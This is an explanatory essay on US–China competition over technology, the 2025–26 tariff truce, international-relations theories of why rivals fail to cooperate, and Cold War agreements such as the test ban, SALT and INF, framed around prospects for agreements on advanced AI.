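# US–China competition for technological leadership and the prospects for international agreements

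## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and two largest military budgets, and for about a decade each government has treated the other as its chief rival. Political scientists call this great-power competition, a sustained rivalry between the most powerful states over military strength, wealth, technology and influence on international rules. It is broader than an arms race and need not lead to war. It also doesn't stop trade, and American and Chinese firms still trade goods worth several hundred billion dollars a year.

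The United States and China are competing over two things, which commentators often treat as one. One is technological leadership, which means inventing key technologies, producing them at scale and spreading them through the world's economies. A country can lead in one of these activities and trail in another. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Japan did much of the early work on the lithium-ion battery, but private Chinese firms now dominate the best versions of it. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China says he does not expect American firms to catch up in the foreseeable future.

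Political leadership means having allies, writing technical standards, and shaping international institutions and the rules that other states follow. A technological lead helps to win it, because a country that buys its networks or AI systems from one supplier tends to adopt that supplier's standards too. A country can still have one without the other. China's factories produce more than America's, but China has nothing comparable to the American network of treaty allies. In the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the Trump administration seeks both. It wants "U.S. technology and U.S. standards" to drive the world forward, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

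### From engagement to rivalry

For roughly three decades, American presidents of both parties pursued engagement with China. They opened the US market to Chinese goods, encouraged investment in China and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, expecting that a richer China would come to accept the existing international order. Barack Obama's 2010 National Security Strategy, which set out his administration's foreign-policy aims, still advocated more engagement.

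Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in 2015, alarmed Washington more than any other Chinese document. It covered ten sectors, including semiconductors, robotics, aircraft and electric vehicles, and set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2025. Chinese officials presented the plan as a way out of low-wage manufacturing, but many American officials read it as a programme for replacing foreign firms with subsidised domestic ones. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, stealing trade secrets by hacking and paying for strategic acquisitions with state money. The United States then imposed tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions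 Since 2018* (2026), and most of them remain in force.

By then the language of American strategy had changed as well. In November 2017 Donald Trump visited Beijing, where companies signed deals worth more than $250 billion. A month later his first National Security Strategy called China and Russia "revisionist powers", said that great-power competition had returned and rejected the premise that engagement would turn rivals into partners. Joe Biden's administration kept that view. Its 2022 strategy described China as the only competitor with both the intent and the growing power to reshape the international order, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a “near-peer”*.

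The current strategy, dated November 2025, is harder to classify. It calls more than thirty years of engagement with China a mistake, yet it also describes the two economies as "near-peers" and puts its Asia policy under the heading "Win the Economic Future, Prevent Military Confrontation". It rejects global domination as an American goal but insists that no other country may achieve it. A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) collection doubts that this almost wholly economic framing will last, because Chinese leaders do not share it and a crisis over Taiwan could quickly bring back the older one.

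The United States and China each now regard their dependence on the other as a weakness to repair. In its recommendations for China's fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for much greater self-reliance in science and technology. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The US government has likewise written that the United States must never depend on an outside power for core components.

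### What each side needs from the other

Direct trade between the United States and China has shrunk. The American deficit in goods with China fell by nearly 32 per cent in 2025, to $202 billion, which The Independent's *U.S. trade deficit slipped to $901 billion last year amid Trump tariffs* attributes to a sharp drop in both exports and imports. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Tariffs Send US Trade Deficit With China to 21-Year Low* (2026) reports that the deficit was the smallest in more than two decades, but the deficits with Mexico and Vietnam rose to records in the same year. Some of the lost trade has probably been rerouted. The White House strategists put China's direct exports to the United States at slightly over 2 per cent of Chinese GDP, down from 4 per cent in 2017, but note that Chinese goods also arrive through middlemen and Chinese-built factories in a dozen other countries.

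A country gains more leverage from selling goods that buyers cannot quickly replace than from trading in large volumes. China's greatest leverage comes from rare earths, a group of seventeen metals that manufacturers use in powerful magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. The International Energy Agency estimates that China does about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining. According to the Congressional Research Service, China also makes about 30 per cent of the world's mature-node chips (the older kinds found in cars and appliances), and an estimated 80 per cent of global drug production depends on Chinese active ingredients.

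China, in turn, depends on foreign companies for the most advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Chinese AI developers want these chips because they are short of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The US government restricts which chips they may buy. In 2026 it approved sales of one capable chip, Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government then held up the deal. In the DigiChina forum of May 2026, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributes the delay to a dispute inside the Chinese government. She says the country's top AI firms want the chips, while security officials fear that buying them will slow the growth of a domestic industry. The government was apparently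 willing to let its AI firms go without some compute to make the country more self-reliant.

### The tariff war of 2025 and the Busan truce

In 2025 both governments tried to turn this dependence into pressure. In February and March Trump placed a tariff of first 10 and then 20 per cent on Chinese goods, on the ground that China had not done enough against the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In April he added 34 per cent to address the trade deficit. China matched the increase, and within days each side had raised its new tariff to 125 per cent. The Congressional Research Service gives these approximate averages, before exemptions:

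| Average tariff (%) | 2017 | 2023 | March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | May 2025 | Nov. 2025 | Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, on Chinese goods | 2.7 | 19 | 39 | 164 | 49 | 39 | 34 |
| China, on US goods | 8 | 21 | 21 | 146 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The United States seemed to have the advantage because China sells it more than four times as much as it buys from it, and so has fewer American goods on which to raise tariffs. Chinese officials therefore responded in other ways, cancelling orders, blacklisting American firms and restricting exports of rare earths. In May negotiators in Geneva cut the new tariffs to 10 per cent for 90 days, and in August both sides extended the arrangement until 10 November.

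It nearly broke down before then. At the end of September the US government extended its export controls to the affiliates of companies already on its lists. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths that would apply worldwide, and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China suspended its October rare-earth controls, lifted the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March and promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans in each of the next three years. The United States halved the fentanyl tariff and suspended both its rule on affiliates and its port measures against Chinese shipping. The White House expected new general licences to effectively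 remove every control China had imposed since 2023, but Reuters' *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* describes the October controls as delayed and the earlier ones as still in place. The precedent for the promised purchases is also discouraging, because China bought 60 per cent less than it had agreed to under a trade deal signed in 2020.

Joe Mazur, an analyst at Trivium China, told Reuters that the year had vindicated a Chinese strategy of "never striking first but always striking back", and that the United States had no leverage comparable to rare earths. He may overstate China's advantage, since China also made concessions and its manufacturers needed relief from the tariffs. But the outcome is hard to explain without China's rare earth controls. Both governments had a reason to seek an agreement because each had found that it could hurt the other badly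 but could not prevent the other from hurting it.

The Busan agreement was limited. The two leaders mostly withdrew measures they had imposed on each other in the preceding months. They did not discuss China's industrial policy, excess manufacturing capacity or reliance on exports, which Trump had cited in April to justify his tariffs. Busan is fairly good evidence that rivals can stop a fight that harms them both, but it tells us less about whether they can build something new together.

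The truce has so far survived several shocks. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed the legal basis for much of Trump's bargaining power. By August, the duties collected on Chinese goods averaged 22.8 per cent of the value of those imports, according to USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate*. In November, a day before the truce was due to expire, China extended its part to 10 January 2027, and *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026) reports that Washington extended its own suspensions too. A plan to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods on each side was still not final, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Chinese officials warned that they would adjust their own tariffs if Washington reimposed the old ones on a new legal basis.

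### One phrase, two meanings

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", or "constructive strategic stability" in the shorter Chinese version. In nuclear strategy, stability means that neither side sees an advantage in striking first, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* treats the new phrase as a Chinese attempt to frame the whole relationship, including politics and economics.

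*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit. It shows that the American account is largely a list of transactions: aircraft, farm goods, mineral supplies, and two new boards to manage disputes over trade and investment. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained "strategic stability" as a set of rules of conduct, under which competition should stay within "proper limits" and each side should respect the other's political system and "core interests". For Beijing, the first of those interests is Taiwan, the self-governing island that it claims as its territory. The White House summary did not mention Taiwan.

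The wording around the phrase supports Liu's view. In May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", which the United States has long demanded in trade. Trump had asked for fair and reciprocal treatment of US companies on his 2017 visit. By September the formula also included respect. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it as "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and China Daily's *New progress in constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability evident* (2026) reports that Wang defined respect as regard for the other side's core interests and major concerns. The White House used only "fair and reciprocal" in the title of its own fact sheet.

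The two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Xi again pressed Trump on Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Such a plan may force the two governments to say what they mean, but until then the ambiguity is useful to both. William Reinsch translates the slogan as "don't rock the boat" in CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* and argues that each country wants time to deal with troubles elsewhere.

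Other governments also have a stake in this competition, and even Western states have differing interests in it. In its strategy, the White House counts on allies and partners, whose economies add $35 trillion to America's $30 trillion, to help counter Chinese trade practices, but it also accuses allies of letting Americans pay for their defence. The German broadcaster DW reported that the strategy sent shock waves through Europe. Liu expects allies to welcome calmer relations but worry that Trump and Xi will settle questions of technology and Taiwan without them. Some allies have leverage of their own, as the Netherlands and Taiwan do through their positions in chipmaking.

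### Advanced AI and three separate claims

Both governments' plans give a special place to AI because it may prove a transformative technology, one that changes economies and military power as deeply as steam power, electricity or nuclear weapons did. Frontier AI means the most capable models in existence at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every domain. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, which is a much looser sense.)

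People debating whether Washington and Beijing could agree to limit such systems tend to conflate three claims. The mildest is that rivalry makes agreements harder. Few would dispute this, since the two sides reached their tariff truce only after months of mutual damage and still sustain it through short extensions.

The Busan agreement counts against the much stronger claim that rivalry always makes agreements impossible. But cooperation was easier in this case because tariffs and export licences are visible to the firms that pay or need them. Each government therefore learns quickly if the other breaks the agreement, and can respond in kind. An agreement on AI might cover activities that are easier to hide.

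The remaining claim is that a sufficient lead in advanced AI would let one country set the terms alone, so the winner would not need agreements. This could be true even if rivals are able to cooperate. A government that believed this claim might turn down a fair and verifiable offer because it expected to do better by winning.

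## Why might rivals turn down an agreement that benefits both?

A government may refuse an agreement that would benefit it even if it has no hope of winning outright. No world government exists to enforce states' promises or to rescue a state that trusted the wrong partner. Political scientists call this condition anarchy. Most agree that it makes cooperation harder, but they have argued for decades about how. The answer matters in practice because a measure that removes one obstacle may do nothing about another.

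### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states care about relative gains, meaning what they gain from an agreement compared with what their rival gains. In his view, a state will reject even a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more, because the partner may later become an enemy and turn its extra wealth into weapons. Grieco wrote as a realist, seeing the struggle for security and power as the main fact of international politics. He was answering the liberal institutionalists, who thought that international institutions could help states cooperate despite anarchy.

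Suppose an agreement gives state A 10 units and state B 14. Let r, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much A cares about the gap. A then values the agreement at

(1 − r) × 10 + r × (10 − 14) = 10 − 14r.

A accepts only if r is below 10/14, or about 0.71. B values the same agreement at 14 − 10r, which is always positive, so B would sign whatever the value of r. If r is too high for A to accept, B can transfer 2 units to A. Each side then gets 12 and values the agreement at 12 − 12r, which is positive for any r below 1. Concern about relative gains is therefore usually a reason to bargain over shares rather than reject the agreement. The exception is when r equals 1, because equal gains are then worth zero to both sides and any unequal split makes one side worse off by exactly as much as it makes the other better off.

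Grieco's formula values an agreement at the state's own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k is the state's sensitivity to that gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that under this formula a state would accept some deals that Grieco's verbal rule says it should refuse. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the state values the deal at 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5 and signs it.

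Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. The Busan truce fits this point, since Washington had reason to sign even if China gained more.

In 1991, Duncan Snidal narrowed Grieco's claim further by showing that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation most when only two states matter, and less as more states are added. In the same agreement, A gains 10 and B gains 14. Suppose A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all other states. If B is the only other state, A scores 10 − 14 = −4 and refuses. If a third state, C, stays outside the deal and gains nothing, the others' average gain falls to 7, so A scores +3 and signs. This result is less reassuring for the United States and China because the calculation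 depends on A fearing C as much as B, and no third country comes near either of them in combined economic and military weight.

Robert Powell argued that states worry about relative gains because of the possibility of war. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but a state will refuse a deal that gives its rival more if the rival could use the extra gains to attack it at a tolerable cost. When force is too costly to use, the same states accept the same terms. If he is right, relative gains should matter little in the soybean trade and a lot in advanced chips, which is roughly how American policy treats them.

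### The security dilemma

A second explanation is the security dilemma, which can arise even if neither side minds the other's prosperity. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the steps one state takes for its own safety can make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, pointed out that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, since he overlooked how exposed the Germans already felt.

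Agreement can fail even if both sides want the same thing. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave has reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too.

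Whether rivals cooperate depends heavily on how badly a state would be hurt if it trusted its rival and the rival cheated. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets built the bomb first.

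Jervis identifies two variables that make the dilemma better or worse. One is the offence–defence balance. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the arms race dies down. If attack is cheaper, or if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, each side must react fast and on thin evidence. The other variable is whether defensive arms can be told from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening its neighbours, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. Together the variables produce four situations:

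| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | The most dangerous case: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe with similar forces |
| **Arms can be told apart** | Aggression is possible, but preparations for it give some warning | The safest case: both sides can protect themselves without threatening each other |

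Jervis argues that nuclear weapons have the same effect as a strong advantage for defence, even though no defence against them works. A state deters attack through second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Both sides can have this capability at once, and neither has to match every weapon the other builds to keep it. In 1978 Jervis estimated that the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

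Many practitioners doubted that anyone could tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis concedes that no simple definition exists, but argues that some cases are still clear, such as fortifications, which can't occupy territory.

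Governments also misjudge the offence–defence balance. Before 1914, most expected a short war that the attacker would win, because Bismarck had won his wars that way. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage, and the war was long and enormously deadly. In the 1930s, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again, but Germany found a way to attack successfully.

A larger limit of the security dilemma is that it explains conflict only between states that would accept the status quo. In the 1930s, British and French forces were relaxed enough that Germany could have felt safe, but it wanted to change the status quo. The theory gives a government little help in judging whether its rival wants more than safety. Washington and Beijing don't even agree on what the status quo is over Taiwan.

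### Repeated play

Many theorists think an arms race is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the stag hunt, each side gains by cheating a trustworthy partner. Suppose two states get 3 points each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state scores more by cheating, whatever its rival does, so in a single round both cheat and get 1 point each instead of 3.

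Repetition can make cheating less attractive, because a state that cheats now can lose the benefits of cooperation later. Let w be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, and suppose its rival stops cooperating for good once it notices cheating. Cheating gains 2 points in each round until the rival notices and loses 2 points in every round after that. If the rival notices after one round, keeping the agreement pays when w is at least 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.71 if the rival needs two rounds to notice, and to about 0.84 if it needs four. Slow detection can therefore cause an agreement to fail even between quite patient governments.

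Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane generalised this reasoning in 1985, arguing that cooperation under anarchy depends on how far states' interests overlap, how much later rounds matter to them (the "shadow of the future"), and how many players take part. Later rounds matter more when states have long time horizons, the stakes recur regularly, information about what others are doing is reliable, and states learn quickly when others change course. Having few players helps because each can identify and punish a cheat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, observes that a pause in AI development agreed between the two leading powers would have few players and a large shared stake.

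An agreement is easiest to enforce when only two states are competing, but Snidal's result shows that concern about relative gains also harms cooperation most in that case. I see no general way to combine the two effects, since their sizes depend on what the agreement covers.

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) separates the problem of enforcing an agreement from the earlier problem of bargaining over its terms. The more states value future benefits, the easier an agreement is to enforce but the harder it is to reach, because terms that will last for decades are worth holding out for. Fearon thinks such holding out explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the fear of cheating does. It may also help explain why Washington and Beijing have found it easier to extend their tariff truce for short periods than to reach a permanent settlement.

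### Bluffing, and promises that a stronger state would not keep

War is the most destructive way for a negotiation to fail, and theorists have used it to study why other negotiations fail. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. State D has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over it, state R has a 30 per cent chance, and each would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. The expected value of war is then 60 for D and 20 for R, so both would prefer any split that gives D between 60 and 80. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to find such a split.

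Rivals may turn down an agreement that benefits both partly because each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Russia's confidence led it to refuse repeated offers of compromise.

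A government can make its word more believable by taking a step that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops. But as Fearon notes, such signals can raise the risk of war.

The other obstacle, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, would remain even if both states were honest. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to show restraint afterwards. Suppose two states, D and R, are competing for a prize that yields 100 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period would settle who gets both. R is growing so fast that D's chance of winning a war will fall from 70 per cent now to 10 per cent in the second period. If they fight now, D can expect 130 and R 50, after each loses 10 in the war. A 70–30 split in both periods would give D 140 and R 60, which is better for both, but R cannot credibly promise to keep to that split once it is stronger.

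D still can't rely on R's promise. In the second period R could get 80 by fighting, so it will leave D no more than 20. Even if R gave D the whole prize in the first period, D would end up with at most 120, which is less than it can expect from fighting now. If D's chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, D could count on at least 50 in the second period, and R could offer enough in the first to keep the peace. The danger in this example comes from a shift in power so large and rapid that no promise can offset it.

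Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in three situations that Fearon had treated separately: preventive war, attacks prompted by the advantage of striking first, and bargaining over things that themselves confer bargaining power. At Munich in 1938, for example, giving up Czechoslovakia's defences also weakened its friends' position in later negotiations. A technology with great military value could also confer bargaining power. Powell also warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label. Almost any failed negotiation involves promises that somebody doubted, so the idea explains a case only if one can say in advance whose power was going to grow, and by how much.

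It is hard to say whether the United States or China is D. An American official may fear China's growing manufacturing strength, while a Chinese official may fear that an American lead in AI will widen, so each could see its own country as D. Either country could act on that fear without starting a war, by refusing an agreement or restricting exports. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI programme, though they do not rule it out.

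### Rising powers and the "Thucydides's Trap"

In his power transition theory, set out in 1958, A. F. K. Organski argued that peace is most secure when one state is clearly the strongest, and that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. This contradicts the older belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Fearon argues that growth alone does not explain a preventive war, because the two states could adjust their bargain as their strength changed. In his account, they fight only if the rising state cannot commit itself to future terms.

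Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularized the idea as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison examined sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and found that twelve ended in war.

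Twelve of the sixteen cases ended in war, but that 75 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China. Critics object that Allison's team chose the cases by judgement and not from a complete list of power shifts, and an episode that passed quietly is easier to overlook than one that ended in war. Some of the cases fit poorly. Germany in 1914 feared the growth of Russia at least as much as Britain feared the growth of Germany, and Japan in 1941 was far from overtaking the United States. Several states appear in more than one case, so the cases are not independent tests.

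Some of the power shifts Allison studied did not end in war. Britain accepted the rise of the United States in the early twentieth century without fighting it. Both of the cases that began after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany in Europe, also passed without a war between the rivals. Nuclear weapons are one plausible reason, although two cases are too few to establish it. Allison's count supports the conclusion that power shifts between major states have often been dangerous, but it is weak evidence about whether two such states can agree on a particular problem during the shift.

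### A shared harm, a weapon and a prize

These theories give different answers for different kinds of problem. No government cares so much about relative gains that it would spend nothing to prevent a disaster that hurt both sides equally, such as a pandemic. Lieshout's point about the alternative to agreement applies fully here. The security dilemma is also mild, because a vaccine factory threatens nobody. The two countries would mostly argue over who pays, with each hoping the other will do more. Fearon's bargaining problem is more likely to cause delay here than outright refusal.

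All of the obstacles apply to an agreement limiting a weapon. Relative gains matter because the side that comes out ahead may be able to use its advantage. If Jervis is right, limits will be easiest to agree on where defence is strong and inspectors can recognise the forbidden arms. Cooperation through repeated play also requires that each side can catch cheating before the cheater benefits. If the weapon would shift the balance of power quickly, a promise of later restraint has little credibility because of the commitment problem, so limits need to take effect before the shift.

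Agreement is hardest when only one side can win the prize. Repeated play offers almost no help, because a side that has lost everything cannot punish the winner later. Fearon considered whether prizes that cannot be divided might cause wars, and found this less convincing than his other explanations. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, agrees, arguing that rivals can usually trade one issue against another or even draw lots. But if the prize is control over everyone else, nobody could make the winner keep its side of the trade afterwards. The winner's promise is far more credible if the loser keeps a second-strike capability, or anything else that the winner still needs or fears.

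## What did the United States and the Soviet Union manage to agree on?

The Cold War shows that rivals can reach agreements that work. From the late 1940s until about 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union led opposing military alliances, backed opposite sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. Their first attempt at a large bargain, the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed. In later decades they reached many agreements, several of which worked well, though the Soviet leadership had already decided to break one of them when it signed.

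### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox, whose most common form killed about a third of its victims. The WHO's director general had suggested the same thing in 1953. The United States thought it too expensive at the time, and the Soviet Union had already walked out of the organisation, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*.

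The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Zhdanov promised 25 million doses of heat-resistant vaccine a year. The Americans were unenthusiastic because, according to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, they were paying for a WHO campaign against malaria that had no role for the Soviets, and the smallpox plan was a Soviet bid to take the lead. For several years the smallpox programme had five staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000.

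Lyndon Johnson changed the American position in 1965 and backed smallpox eradication. Mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, which doomed the malaria campaign, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. Smallpox was also an easier target because it had no animal host. When the WHO began its intensive campaign in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses used, while the United States gave $25 million directly to the programme, which cost $98 million, and more through the WHO's budget. Vaccinators stopped the last outbreak in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

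Competition for influence in the developing world first delayed the campaign to eradicate smallpox, then helped secure funding for it. Johnson's officials told foreign audiences that the campaign would transcend the Cold War, but told Americans that disease bred communism. Manela argues that the WHO was useful because it could take the credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Leaders on both sides took little interest in the programme after approving it, so its American head, Donald Henderson, could quietly settle problems with the quality of Soviet vaccine without embarrassing Moscow.

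### A test ban without inspectors

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded over Bikini atoll with almost twice its expected force, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on ending nuclear tests began the next year and lasted eight years. The main obstacle was underground testing, because seismographs could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States insisted on sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that they might have exposed how far Moscow had exaggerated the size of its arsenal. Eventually the Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans held out for seven.

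An informal pause in nuclear testing began in November 1958. With talks deadlocked, the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 and carried out 31 tests in three months.

The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. The negotiators finished it in less than two weeks. Easy verification made the agreement possible, but it cannot explain why Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted a kind of ban that the Soviet Union had rejected only a year earlier (Federation of American Scientists, *Limited Test Ban Treaty*).

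The treaty is usually attributed to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes cables in which Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, offered another theory. He thought Khrushchev was fighting China for leadership of the communist movement and wanted to isolate it with a popular treaty that it would refuse to sign. Both motives fit the timing. If Harriman was right, the Soviet Union's rivalry with China helped produce its agreement with the United States.

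### Rules for warships

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly bumped each other, and aircraft staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after several close passes over an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. The United States proposed talks that year, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks, shine lights at a ship's bridge or perform aerobatics overhead. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because Moscow temporarily dropped this demand. The issue was still unresolved 45 years later.

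Under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, complaints went through naval attachés, and officers met every year to review them. According to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, the historian David Winkler considers this direct channel between the navies essential to the agreement's survival. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) repeats an estimate that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war, and no serious incident followed.

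The rules covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet vessels rammed two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. At that summer's review, the senior American officer agreed with his Soviet counterpart that sending warships through those waters was needlessly provocative, and he advised his own government against it. The following year the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right.

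### Missiles, satellites and inspectors

At the same Moscow summit, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear arms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two small missile-defence sites, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might strike first and survive the retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. By limiting their defences, both countries preserved their second-strike capability and removed one reason to build more missiles.

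The other agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The ceilings let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States had more of both.

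That omission backfired on the United States. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, and Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, counted on this lead. Gerard Smith, head of the US arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that the arms race would shift to whatever weapons an agreement left free, a warning that gave *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) its title. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

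The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further and abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The Soviets had reason to accept the lopsided numbers, because American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles they gave up could not reach most of the United States.

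Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited former bases at short notice and were stationed outside missile factories. By June 1994 the Americans had carried out 749 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successor states 554, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three a year. Much of the change was due to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to wind down the Cold War. The treaty is therefore good evidence that intrusive inspection can work, but weaker evidence that rivals would accept it at the height of their competition.

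### The ozone layer

Three months before the INF Treaty, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a phase-out.

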